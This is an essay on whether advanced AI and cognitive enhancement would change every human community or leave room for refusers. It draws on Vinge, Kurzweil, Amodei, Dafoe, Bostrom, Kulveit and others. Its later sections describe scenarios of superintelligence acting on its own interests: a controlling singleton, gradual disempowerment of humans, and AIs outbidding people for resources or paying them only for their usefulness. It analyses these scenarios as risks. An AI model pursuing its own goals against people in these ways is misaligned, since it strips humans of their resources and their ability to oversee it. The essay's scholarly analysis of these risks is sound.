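# Would Advanced AI Change Every Human Community, or Would Some Refuse It?

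## What is being asked, and where the question came from

Since the 1960s, mathematicians and inventors have predicted that machines will one day outthink people at almost everything, and that this will change human life beyond recognition. They mostly wrote about humanity as a whole, but communities adopt technology unevenly, for reasons of religion, culture, politics and taste. This raises the narrower question of whether advanced AI would change every community or whether some could refuse it.

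A religious settlement that forbids smartphones could lie ten miles from a town where people ask a superhuman AI about their health, businesses and quarrels, and where some have improved their memories with drugs or implants. The settlement's members farm, run workshops and teach their own children. Even if they all keep the rules, they still live close to the town's prices, medicine and idea of a normal life. Amish church districts and strictly Orthodox Jewish communities already keep roughly similar rules, though they do not yet have neighbours like these.

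### Superintelligence and cognitive enhancement

Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. This follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, "any intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains", quoted in *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025), a study of AI as a means of improving people. The breadth matters here. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, was superhuman only at chess, so anyone who didn't play could ignore it.

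Cognitive enhancement is any deliberate improvement of a healthy person's mental abilities, whether by drugs, implants, genetic selection or close integration with AI. Erler and Müller count a technology as an enhancement if it lifts some function above the normal range or gives people a capacity they normally lack. They admit that the boundary is blurry. A paralysed patient who moves a cursor by thought, for example, has regained an ordinary ability by using one that people normally lack. A community that permits medicine but forbids enhancement would have trouble writing a rule for that case.

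AI and human enhancement overlap in several ways. In the simplest, the AI remains a tool outside the person. A calculator multiplies numbers without changing its owner's ability to do arithmetic, and an AI adviser on diagnoses or investments works in much the same way. Erler and Müller use "intellectual augmentation" as a wider term that covers both such tools and enhancements that alter how a mind functions. Brain-computer interfaces come closer to the mind itself by connecting a brain directly to a computer. The entrepreneur Elon Musk wants them to do much more than restore lost abilities, because he thinks AI will make people obsolete unless they merge with it. Erler and Müller remark that it is much less clear how the merging would work.

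AI could also speed up the development of enhancements that contain no AI, such as drugs. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. A community that banned every computer would still have to decide whether to use the drugs that came out of such research.

### Using a technology and being changed by it

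Adoption is a person's or community's own use of a technology. Universal adoption is the claim that every community would come to use advanced AI or enhancement. Universal effect is the weaker claim that these technologies would change every community, including those that use neither.

If using a technology changes the user, then a technology that everyone adopts will affect everyone, but it can also affect people who never adopt it. The settlement without smartphones could keep out every device and pill and still be changed by them. Suppose the town's machines start making furniture at a tenth of the settlement's price. The settlement's workshops would lose their customers. Suppose also that the town cures an illness that still kills people in the settlement. Some parents would start to doubt the rule, and some of their children would leave.

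The claim that advanced AI would change every human community is true by definition if even a satellite passing overhead counts as an effect. For the claim to be worth arguing about, "changed" has to mean that something the community itself cares about is different, such as how its members earn a living, who holds authority, or whether enough young people stay for the place to continue. The claim could then be false, because a settlement whose rich neighbours protect it and buy its cheese might carry on much as before.

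The claim that every community will adopt advanced AI can mean that they necessarily will or that they probably will. "Necessarily" means that no arrangement would let a community hold out, so a single durable holdout would refute the claim. "Probably" is a claim about odds, and universal adoption can be very unlikely even when each community is very likely to adopt. If a thousand communities decide independently, each with a 99% chance of adopting, ten will refuse on average. The chance that all thousand adopt is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

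Real communities don't decide independently. A war or a collapsing market can push many of them the same way at once, and any argument for universal adoption has to rely on some shared pressure like this. Universal effect is easier to defend because one change in the world economy, or in who governs, can reach every community at the same time without anyone having to persuade each one.

A community can be changed by its own use of a technology, by other people's use of it, or by a decision that a more powerful actor makes for it. The furniture makers and the doubting parents illustrate the second. Erler and Müller give a small present-day example of the third. A company called BrainCo designed a headband that reads electrical activity in the brain and sends teachers data on how attentive their pupils are, and some Chinese schools tried it. It would be odd to say that the pupils who wore the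 headbands had adopted them. Soldiers, who are expected to obey orders, could be in the same position with riskier devices.

A decision from above can be kind as well as coercive. A government that exempts a religious minority from a law is also deciding on that minority's behalf. This matters for the older literature because, when it mentions people who decline at all, it mostly leaves others to decide what happens to them.

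### What the early writers said about people who decline

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He meant a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

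These sentences refer to "man" without separating people who use the machine from those who would rather not, and the argument doesn't depend on that distinction. Six years earlier, Good (1959) had written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology and that people would no longer need to work. The result would be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the matter, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Either outcome would affect people who refused the machines as well as those who welcomed them. In the terms above, Good argued that the effect would be universal and would come through a more powerful actor's decisions, with little role for adoption by ordinary people.

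Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, did allow for refusers. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He expected it between 2005 and 2030 and thought nobody could stop it, even if every government were in deadly fear of the result. He argued that each step in automation brings such a compelling advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", that a law or custom against it only ensures that someone else gets there first.

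This is an argument that the technology will exist somewhere, though people often take it as an argument that everyone must adopt it. A custom that forbids thinking machines won't keep them out of the world, but it might still keep them out of the community that holds it, and nothing in Vinge's reasoning up to that point rules this out. His best case includes people who decline. He hoped that humans would become their own successors, and added, "For those who remained unaltered, the goal would be benign treatment". That treatment might even give them the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. Vinge hoped the powerful would behave this way, but he offers no mechanism to ensure it.

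Vinge was also uneasy about amplifying the intelligence of individual humans. One of his informal reviewers had objected that it creates "a rather sinister elite", and he largely agreed. He wrote that people have evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be much gentler than an enhanced human one. If so, unaltered people would have more to fear from enhanced neighbours than from machines. He also noted that losers in today's world tend to copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. That outcome is milder, but a community trying to stay as it was would still end up adopting the technology.

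In *A singularity q + a* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil defined the Singularity as the point at which technical progress becomes so fast that "unenhanced human intelligence will be unable to follow it". He predicted that it would happen in 2045. Asked whether religious and political leaders would object, he answered that objections to the plough hadn't stopped people from using it. He expected the change to arrive through many small steps, each apparently harmless. He also didn't think cost would shut anyone out for long, because information technologies halve in price roughly every year. The delay between an early version for the rich and a cheap one for everybody was then about a decade, and he expected it to shrink to two or three years.

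These arguments don't all bear on refusal. Falling prices help people who can't afford a technology, but they don't persuade people who can afford it and still say no. The plough spread in spite of its critics, but some of them may never have used one. The small steps are a more serious difficulty for a community that wants to hold out, because a rule needs a clear line, and a long series of modest improvements may never provide one. TWiT's *Beyond AGI* reports a later interview in which Kurzweil kept to a date around 2045 and said that merging with AI is "not going to require surgery". That would make the line even harder to draw, because a community can easily write a rule about implants but would find it much harder to say when an ordinary-looking device has become part of somebody's mind.

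Kurzweil (2005) gives his fullest treatment of people who stay as they are in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He writes that superhuman intelligences will look to biological humans like "devoted servants", and that granting the humans' wishes will take up only a trivial part of the servants' powers. In an imagined conversation, Molly, a woman of 2004, asks George, a machine intelligence of 2048, what happens if she wishes to remain as she is. George says he will be devoted to her in any event, though he would like to be more than her servant. Molly isn't reassured. She points out that a biological person uses matter and energy very inefficiently, and she foresees "a lot of pressure to go over to the other side".

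Kurzweil, who appears in the conversation as himself, replies that the whole biosphere is less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system. Preserving it would take very little of the new civilisation's resources, and he thinks the biological heritage is worth that much, just as people today try to preserve the rainforest. Molly answers that people are doing a wonderful job with the rainforest, that there might still be a little of it left, and that people like her will end up like the endangered species. "Or extinct ones," adds Ned Ludd, the legendary machine-breaker. Ludd has complained earlier that humans will become contented pets rather than free men, a thought he credits to Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who became the Unabomber.

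Kurzweil deserves credit for giving his critics such good lines. The arithmetic shows that sparing the unenhanced would take few resources, but not that anyone would choose to do it. The rainforest is an awkward precedent, since people could afford to preserve it and often don't. Ludd's complaint would hold even if the unenhanced were spared completely. A community that continues because its superiors value it as heritage has avoided adoption, but it has lost the power to decide its own future, which for many communities was the reason for having rules.

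### Amodei's opt-out problem

In 2024 Amodei gave the worry a more practical form under the heading "The opt-out problem". He wrote that some people, in rich and poor countries alike, may decline the benefits of AI, and compared them to the anti-vaccine movement and to Luddites in general. He was troubled by a feedback loop. AI improves people's decisions, but the people who decide badly may be the most likely to decline it. The gap would then keep widening as everyone else got better at making decisions, and Amodei thought this could even produce a "dystopian underclass".

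The loop has two parts, and either could hold without the other. The first is the widening gap, which requires only that AI keeps improving its users' decisions by more than the refusers improve on their own. That could happen even if the refusers were very wise. The second is the claim that refusers are the people least able to choose well. This fits someone who turns down a vaccine because of a rumour better than it fits a congregation that has argued about telephones for a century. The gap is also relative, so people can fall ever further behind their neighbours while living no worse than their grandparents did. Whether they then form an underclass depends on what the neighbours can do to them and on what they themselves want.

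The commentator Richard D. North objected to the comparison with Luddites on different grounds in *Some extracts from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace"* (2025). He argued that a person might reasonably refuse the AI that fills social media with falsehoods and accept the AI that improves medicine. Such selective adoption makes "opting out" seem too blunt a term. In his closing pages, Amodei counts autonomy over one's own life among the basic human intuitions and concedes that not everyone will share the values in his vision. But he also expects AI to become so cheap and so broadly effective in the long run that the present economic order stops making sense, a change nobody can opt out of by declining to buy a device.

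### The positions in brief

Believers in universal adoption argue that a group with superhuman help will out-earn, out-invent and if necessary outfight a group without it, and that its lead will grow with time. In their view, refusers can then adopt AI too, dwindle as their members leave, or come under the authority of somebody who makes the choice for them. Conviction may delay this by a generation or two, but every later generation would also have to refuse, because the refusal ends once any one of them gives in.

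Superintelligence could affect every community even if some never adopted it. Those communities would still share markets, borders, an atmosphere and governments with people who did, and superintelligence would change all of these. If it came to hold power of its own, as in some of the scenarios the physicist Max Tegmark has described, even the most isolated village would live on terms it had no part in setting.

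Those who expect refusal to last reply that communities don't judge technologies by advantage alone. Some knowingly give up income and convenience every day to keep their way of life. They might have to give up less in a world made rich by AI, since it could easily leave a few million people alone. Such communities also decide on each technology separately. They may accept new medicines, refuse AI companions and implants, and keep trading with nearby towns. If the young still stay and the elders still make the decisions, members could fairly say that their community had changed only as much as it intended.

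## The argument that competition forces every group to adopt

Vinge's argument explains why a useful machine would exist, but not why people who dislike it would have to use it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, worked on that second question as an academic. His theory, which he called military-economic adaptationism, holds that military and economic competition pushes societies towards the technologies that give them an advantage, whatever their members would otherwise prefer.

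### From free choice to pressure

According to the theory, when a new technology appears, each group is at first free to ignore it, ban it or play with it. Then one group finds a use that makes it richer or stronger. Even if that group has no hostile plans, it now has more to spend on land, trade and soldiers. Eventually its neighbours either adopt the technology too or lose resources to the groups that have.

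Dafoe restated this in a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Historians of technology have a saying that technology merely opens a door and doesn't force anyone to do anything. Dafoe replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". His main example is Japan, which gave up firearms for about two centuries until Commodore Perry's steamships arrived in 1853.

This pressure continues between wars because people anticipate them. A government can imagine a defeat and reform before it happens, much as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing planes. Cost can also force change. Dafoe cites the historian Thomas Hughes, who described how Britain long kept small local power stations because they suited its tradition of local government. Dafoe says this lasted until the Second World War, when the cost became excessive and the country moved towards a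 national grid. But Parliament had set up a board to build that grid in 1926, so cost was already a pressure in peacetime.

This pressure applies only to uses of AI that bring an advantage. A country might lose a war because it refused military AI, but not because it refused AI companions. A community could therefore adopt the uses it needs to keep up with its rivals and refuse the rest.

The theory also doesn't strictly predict universal adoption. It fits a group that keeps its rule and loses resources just as well as one that gives in. How much the loss matters to the group depends on how large it is and whether the group can live on what is left.

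### Why close-up studies find freedom

Many historians and sociologists of technology would reject this account. The social constructivists among them study how particular people shape machines, and they find competing visions, dead ends and accidents. For instance, nothing fixed the form of the bicycle in advance. Dafoe began his doctorate at Cornell in a department known for this approach. His teachers told him that technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and carries society along, was a straw man that no serious scholar defended.

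Dafoe noticed that researchers' conclusions tended to depend on the scale they studied. Those who looked closely at daily decisions found people choosing, while those who looked at centuries found trends that nobody seemed to have chosen. Dafoe thinks both can be right. A carpenter can choose his tools freely on any given morning, but a survey of the workshops still open after 200 years would mostly find profitable tools.

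Dafoe explains this with layers of selection. Personal and local decisions sit inside a culture, the culture inside economic competition, and the economy inside military competition. In his thesis, he made the natural environment the outermost layer, because a society can beat every rival and still ruin its own soil. The outer layers may act rarely, but they can undo decisions made in the inner ones. A ten-year study of one town will seldom include the wars that fill a history of its continent.

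Dafoe also offers an analogy with the tides. In this analogy, scientists know that wind and thrown stones make waves. A colleague reports that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead, but can't say how the Moon moves it. The others would be wrong to dismiss the pattern for lack of a mechanism, though they would be right to ask for one. Dafoe proposes military and economic competition as the mechanism for the long trends that earlier determinists had credited to technology itself.

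Some statistical evidence supports the long-run pattern. *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) recorded which of 46 military technologies were present in 373 pre-industrial polities across 35 regions and almost 10,000 years. As networks of exchange grew outwards from central Eurasia, regions that had lagged behind gained military technology faster and came to share many of the same weapons and defences. A polity's size and the sophistication of its government had no detectable effect on its military technology, but its region's closeness to the Silk Routes did. This roughly fits Dafoe's theory, because a society's neighbours mattered more than its own characteristics.

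The data can't show whether latecomers copied the weapons or were taken over by better-armed neighbours. Adaptationism covers both, but a community deciding whether to hold out would care very much which was more common. Turchin and colleagues also counted only independent polities. An unarmed minority living safely within a larger state would not appear in their records as a holdout, and most of today's refusing communities are in that position.

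### Losing without a fight

Bostrom made a related argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined minds that can copy themselves quickly, perhaps as computer programs, and that compete for resources with no authority above them. Some spend part of their time and income on things people value for their own sake, such as jokes, art, friendship and play. Bostrom called these minds eudaemonic agents, after the Greek word for flourishing. Others spend everything on growing and making more copies. Even if neither kind attacks the other, the second grows faster, and its share of all resources rises until the first kind's share is negligible.

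People may have come to enjoy art and humour partly because showing wit or skill once helped their ancestors win mates and allies. Such displays may not always give people an advantage. In one of Bostrom's bleaker scenarios, minds hand over one mental function after another to specialised programs until nobody in the economy experiences anything, even though it is still growing.

This problem affects adopters as well as refusers. A family that accepts brain implants to keep up, but still takes Sundays off, would feel the same pressure from families that work on Sundays. Adopting a technology relieves the pressure only until a competitor gives up something more. Bostrom presented these scenarios as dangers to guard against, not as forecasts, and the remedy he considered was worldwide coordination, possibly under a singleton.

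### What a shrinking share means

Peaceful growth elsewhere can quickly shrink a group's share of the world economy. Suppose a group that refuses AI produces 1% of world output and grows by 1% a year, while everyone else grows by 10%. After 50 years, the group's output has multiplied by about 1.6 and everyone else's by about 117. The group's share of world output has then fallen to about 0.014%, roughly a seventieth of what it was.

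The result depends heavily on the growth rate outside the group:

| Yearly growth outside the group | Outside output after 50 years | Group's share after 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 2.7 times larger | 0.61% |
| 5% | 11 times larger | 0.14% |
| 10% | 117 times larger | 0.014% |
| 18% | about 3,900 times larger | 0.0004% |

Economists disagree about which row is realistic. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a survey of estimates, lists predicted boosts to growth from 0.15 to 30 percentage points. ChatGDP's blog post on poor countries, *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, uses about 18% a year for a fully automated economy and cites AI experts who forecast roughly 5% in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. At 2%, the refusers would hardly notice the difference for a generation, so the argument's urgency depends on forecasts of very fast growth.

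Assuming constant growth rates could understate the gap. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers economies that can turn output into more machine labour, which then produces more output. In its simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast and its lead widens by itself. The essay acknowledges that most economists don't expect such an acceleration.

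Adopting AI late can also be costly. ChatGDP models developing countries that follow the same path of automation as the leaders, but ten years behind. After 25 years, their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. These countries eventually get the same boost, but a group that refuses permanently never does.

A falling share, like the widening gap that worried Amodei, is not in itself a loss. If machines elsewhere make cloth and medicine very cheaply, a group whose income has grown by 60% can buy much more of both. It suffers only when it needs something scarce that richer outsiders also want.

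Land is the clearest case. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* suggests that housing could absorb much of the wealth in a very rich AI economy, as it already does in rich countries. If the price of farmland near the settlement rose with outside incomes, by 10% a year, while each farming family's income rose by 1%, a farm that costs five years' income today would cost about 357 years' income after half a century. Landowning families could stay on their farms, but they couldn't buy farms for their children. A yearly land tax of 1% of the farm's value would grow from 5% of the family's income to more than three and a half times its income. The family would have to sell, even though nobody had set out to remove it. Prices might not rise this much for remote land, or for farmland in general if machines could grow food on very little of it.

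Large families make the problem worse. The 60% gain is in the group's total income, so if its population grew by 3% a year, income per person would fall by more than half over the 50 years.

Armed force also depends on relative strength, because rifles that kept a settlement safe in one decade may be useless against the drones of the next. But a group with 1% of world output could never have beaten the other 99%, so it was already relying on their restraint. A large bloc that can now defend itself would lose much more. At the same growth rates, its share of world output would fall from 30% to about 0.6%.

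Each voter has one vote regardless of income, so a poor community whose children stay in it can gain votes while its share of economic output collapses. Rich outsiders might still overwhelm its political influence through lobbying and advertising. Whether a vote keeps protecting the group depends on the state it lives in, which is partly why the competition argument is stronger for countries than for minorities inside them.

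### Rivals, sellers and protectors

The competitive pressure Dafoe describes depends on real rivalry. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Britain has nuclear weapons and mostly friendly neighbours, and doesn't plan its housing around the threat of a French invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, and that this can weaken selection at the military level, but he added that appeals to national security still move politicians almost everywhere. A village mostly competes for customers, land and young people. A settlement that grows its own food and sells a little cheese has few rivals for customers, but it may still compete with the nearby town to keep its teenagers.

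The advantage must also be one that the refusers can't buy from outside. If they can buy AI-designed drugs from the town and hire an accountant there who uses AI for their tax returns, they get some of the benefit without using the technology themselves. Forethought expects a good deal of such selling, because AI companies would compete fiercely for foreign customers and a government would need a large, well-coordinated effort to stop them. Forethought also expects lagging countries to copy the leader's inventions, and regards this as the strongest objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest.

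A reader's reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong disputes the part about copying. The reader argues that once AI systems do the research inside a data centre, no human employees would know the secrets, so human spies would have nobody to recruit. Even a small nation with a long enough head start could then leave the others behind. That would be very bad for countries trying to catch up, but it matters less to a community that only wants to buy medicine and never wanted to copy the inventions. Such a community needs a willing seller and enough money to pay, and the money may be harder to find. *ChatGDP* argues that in poor countries, cheap imports are of limited use to people whose own incomes stay low.

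Shops don't sell some advantages. A farmer can't buy a neighbour's quicker judgement in a negotiation unless somebody or something negotiates for the farmer. If the community hires an outsider for that as well, it begins to depend on people who don't share its rules.

The argument changes most when a group has a protector. A minority inside a strong state doesn't have to win wars or hold territory, because the state does that for it. The state still faces competitive pressure, so it would probably use military AI itself, but it can leave a small group alone without losing much. If the group produces 1% of output, the state would lose about 1% even if the group left the economy entirely. In the example above, the loss falls to 0.014%. As the group falls further behind, the state gives up less by protecting it, although the group also has less to offer in return.

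Self-interest could give a majority a reason to protect a minority. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them shut out the other 49 and outgrew them, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might prefer a rule against shutting anybody out. Forethought doesn't think this caution would always prevail, because a shared ideology could keep the winners together. A religious minority that rejects the ideology would then be in particular danger.

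### When people can refuse to deal

So far the refusers have lived with the terms the market offered. They might also decline to deal with people who use a technology they distrust. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) used game theory to study a similar choice. Everyone in their model uses some AI, so it applies only by analogy to people who use none.

In the model, pairs of strangers meet once, and each can cooperate or cheat. In the paper's illustrative numbers, two cooperators get 3 each and two cheaters get 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. Some people are selfish, while others are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation for its own sake but cheat if they expect the other person to cheat. Nobody can tell which type a stranger is.

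In Ao and Wu's model, each person acts through an AI, and the other side can see which kind. A "moral AI" cannot cheat, while an unconstrained AI lets its user cooperate or cheat. Choosing the moral AI makes a promise to cooperate believable, so cooperation can begin even when conditional cooperators are too few to trust one another without it. But selfish people can also see who uses the moral AI, so they keep the unconstrained one, cheat those users and earn more. Ao and Wu assume that whichever type of person earns more becomes more common over time. If conditional cooperators start above a sixth of the population, their share falls to a sixth, and by then nobody uses the moral AI.

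This result assumes that people must deal with whomever they meet. Ao and Wu then let either side walk away, which gives both a fixed payoff. If that payoff is below 0, walking away is worse than being cheated, so nobody walks away and the moral AI disappears as before.

If the payoff for staying apart is between 0 and 3, a better outcome becomes possible, in which everyone uses the moral AI and turns away anyone who doesn't. A selfish person who switches to the unconstrained AI gets only the payoff for staying apart, which is less than the 3 available from an honest deal. Selfish people therefore use the moral AI too, and they no longer earn more than the others. The threat works because staying apart is bearable for the person who refuses but still leaves the person turned away worse off.

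This outcome is possible but not guaranteed. If staying apart is worth 2, for example, there is another equilibrium, or stable pattern of choices, whenever conditional cooperators make up more than a third of the population. Some users of the moral AI then risk dealing with the other group, and selfish people again come out ahead. The payoffs don't determine which pattern people settle into. That depends heavily on what they expect of each other, so a community with firm shared rules might manage a boycott that scattered individuals could not.

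The analogy with a refusing settlement is weakest where the model gives everyone the same payoff for staying apart. A settlement with good land and its own schools might do fairly well alone. But a boycott by a settlement that made up 1% of the economy would put little pressure on the town. The settlement's payoff from staying apart could also fall over time, as it would under the rising land tax. Once living apart became worse than a bad bargain with the town, the settlement would have reason to accept the bargain, whatever it thought of the town's machines.

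### Does believing in the pressure create it?

Constructivists have a further objection, which is political as well as historical. Dotson (2015), who works in science and technology studies, examines how people come to believe that certain technologies are obligatory or unavoidable. On this view, social arrangements produce the belief, and it harms democracy because citizens won't argue about something they think they can't change. The objection applies readily to AI, because if each company races because it is sure the others will, their shared belief creates much of the competition they describe as outside their control.

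Dafoe accepts part of this. He told 80,000 Hours that because so much competitive pressure works through people's expectations, an observer could equally well say that an ideology of capitalism or military greatness is driving events. But he replies that reformers need an accurate picture of what will resist them. In some situations the system resists as hard as anyone pushes it, and people who don't know this will waste effort there that could have changed something elsewhere.

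One way to tell the two explanations apart is to see what happens when a group stops believing it has to adopt the technology. If it adopted the technology mainly because of that belief, it can drop it without losing much. If competition was the main reason, the group will lose customers or territory even though all its members have changed their minds. Many cases will be mixed, since the threat in an arms race that starts from a mistaken fear becomes real once the other side has armed. Both countries then have to stop, so persuading one isn't enough.

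## What a superintelligence would add to that argument

In the competition argument, people use technology against one another. A tractor lowers its owner's costs, and the neighbours then have to compete with the owner. A superintelligence might also act for itself. It could buy land, argue with the elders, or run the government that collects the settlement's taxes. Refusing to use it would not determine how it treated the people who refused. The gap in judgement that worried Amodei would be widest when they had to negotiate with it.

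*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to distrust precedent. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. Printing presses and cameras changed how culture spread, but people still wrote the books and chose which ones to pass on. AI could take over that thinking as well. Every community that has held out against a technology so far has had human neighbours who needed other humans.

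### One power at the top

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxes and the allocation of land. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligence that nothing else could challenge. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that one will eventually form, partly because human organisation has already grown from bands to states and international bodies.

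A singleton would end the military rivalry that Dafoe's theory is based on. With no rivals, it would have no strategic reason to press AI on a farming village, and it could exempt the village from a rising land tax. Bostrom notes that a singleton could contain many societies with different aims, as a liberal democracy does. It might be almost undetectable in daily life, and a good one might keep a variety of societies on purpose, as insurance against its own mistakes.

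The same powers would let a superintelligence stop communities from refusing change. A government that persecutes a minority today may lose a war, lose people to emigration, or give way to reformers who have seen better abroad. None of these checks would work against a bad singleton, because nowhere would be outside its control. Bostrom adds that surveillance and mind control might make it permanent. Religious minorities have outlived many hostile governments, but they might not outlive this one.

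In one of Bostrom's examples, a moral code could spread across the world without a ruler to impose it, if it told its followers to favour one another and they could check who complied. The more people joined, the greater the disadvantage of staying out. If the code required everyone to prove their honesty through an AI, refusers would face something like the boycott in Ao and Wu's model, except that here they would be its targets.

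### Many powerful AIs

Power might instead stay divided among many AIs and their owners. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, reports that he expects wages to fall if machines can cheaply replace people, regulation is light and property rights are strong. Wages would fall to about the price of the machine that does the same work, which may be less than a person needs to live on. All income would go to the owners of capital, and people who own none would depend on charity or redistribution.

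In that world, what refusers own would matter more to them than which machines they use. A settlement that owns its farmland has capital it could live on. A city congregation whose members rent their flats and work for wages could lose its income even if none of them ever used an AI. The summary also quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects machines always to complement some human work. Cowen thinks the people who work best with machines will grow rich and pay others for personal services, such as motivation and friendship. Refusers could offer those services, but they would be working as servants to people whose way of life they had rejected.

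If public support gave every newcomer a share of a common fund, the population would tend to grow until the shares became very small, and programs can copy themselves far faster than families can have children. Parents could instead support their offspring with their own money, but that would be hardest on communities with large families.

*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) gives a physical reason to expect some local freedom even under a powerful central AI. A message takes about a tenth of a second to cross the Earth and return. Tegmark estimates that this wait would feel like four months to a small AI that performs a billion operations a second. It would therefore be very inefficient for a central AI to manage every local decision. But it might delegate those decisions to a nearby machine rather than to the village council.

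### Institutions that stop needing people

People could also lose influence without anybody seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions can't run without people. About 60% of American national income pays for labour. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If machines took over all this work, institutions would have much less reason to give people what they want. States that live on oil revenue already tend to answer less to their citizens because they need little tax from them.

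This weakens the earlier argument that a strong state can cheaply protect a small minority, because someone in power still has to want to protect it. At present, that can be voters, judges or officials. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which AI systems draft the laws, advise the politicians and police the streets, while elections continue but decide less and less. The votes of a congregation and its sympathetic neighbours would then lose their influence.

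Communities could also come to need AI in order to keep refusing it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some parts of culture may become accessible only through an AI, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the legal system, and that laws may become too complex for anyone to follow unaided. A settlement defending its exemption from a regulation would then need an AI to understand the regulation.

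In the milder version of the scenario, people stay rich but matter less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of the Indigenous peoples of North America. Many Indigenous artists use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional work and share it more widely, but their cultures remain marginal within modern states. The comparison isn't very comforting, because those peoples lost much of their land through force and broken treaties before the artistic revival. In the harsher version, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford even necessities.

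A refusing community has some defence against this process. Its own farms, schools and worship still run on human effort, so its leaders still need its members. But the outside world can still affect it through land prices, courts and police. The scenario also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If progress stalled while companies and armies still needed people, people would keep much of their influence. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

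### Why being useful may not be enough

Many people hope that humans and AI will go on needing each other, and that this will keep the relationship good for both. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) tests this hope with a bargaining model. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that leaves both partners better off than they would be alone. For humans, Mohseni takes "alone" to mean their position before AI.

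The model divides one unit of resources between humanity and an AI. Because the AI makes resources more productive when people use them, people no longer need all of them to live as well as before. In the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, if resources become *s* times as productive, people need a share of 1/*s*, so after a tenfold improvement they need a tenth.

An AI that cares nothing for people will leave them resources only to keep their help. If *θ* is the fraction of its output that it could produce without them, it will give up at most 1 − *θ* of its output. An AI that would lose half its output without people might leave them up to half, far more than the tenth they need. If it would lose only 5%, it will leave them at most 5%, and they will end up worse off than before AI existed.

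This condition does not include the AI's raw capability. An AI a thousand times as productive gains a thousand times as much from human help, but it also produces a thousand times as much without that help. Mutual benefit ends in the model because Mohseni assumes that AIs will become more independent as they become more capable, learning to do all human work while robots take over the supply chain for computers. If new jobs that only people could do kept appearing, AIs might never stop depending on people.

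People could also threaten to do damage. The model measures damage relative to what the AI could produce, so the same act of sabotage matters less as the AI grows. Even an AI that still needs people may pay them just enough to keep them working. If they reject the offer, they can't return to the conditions that existed before the AI, because it may still compete with them for land and energy.

Once people have no leverage, their position depends on how much the AI cares about them. If the AI can always use more resources for its goals, Mohseni finds that the care required approaches perfect alignment with human interests as capability grows. Much less care would be enough if the AI's wants had a limit, or if technology shrank human needs as fast as the AI's uses for resources grew. But caring AIs have to compete with uncaring ones, which can grow faster because they keep all the resources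 for themselves. If caring AIs leave people 10% of resources and monitors catch half of the uncaring ones, the penalty has to take at least a fifth of an offender's resources to stop uncaring AIs from spreading.

Most communities would have even less leverage than humanity as a whole. If the AI can buy the same thing from several groups, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A group that alone controls something essential, such as computer chips, can demand more. In one of Mohseni's worked examples, a small elite with that control stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent, even if the AI doesn't care about anybody. To stay better off, the rest of the population needs a highly caring AI much earlier.

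Refusing communities mostly sell food, crafts and labour, which other people sell too. Their rules also tend to keep them out of industries where a seller can control the supply. A settlement might still have leverage if it owned the only good deposit of a mineral that AI needed, or if it and all the other owners sold together, as long as nobody could take the mineral from them.

In the model, the AI might also leave such people alone, which would be better for them. Mohseni agrees that if an AI can get everything it wants without taking anything people have, they lose nothing when it stops dealing with them. A settlement that never wanted a partnership would be content with that. But an AI with open-ended goals would also want the settlement's land, and it could outbid the farmers without threatening anyone.

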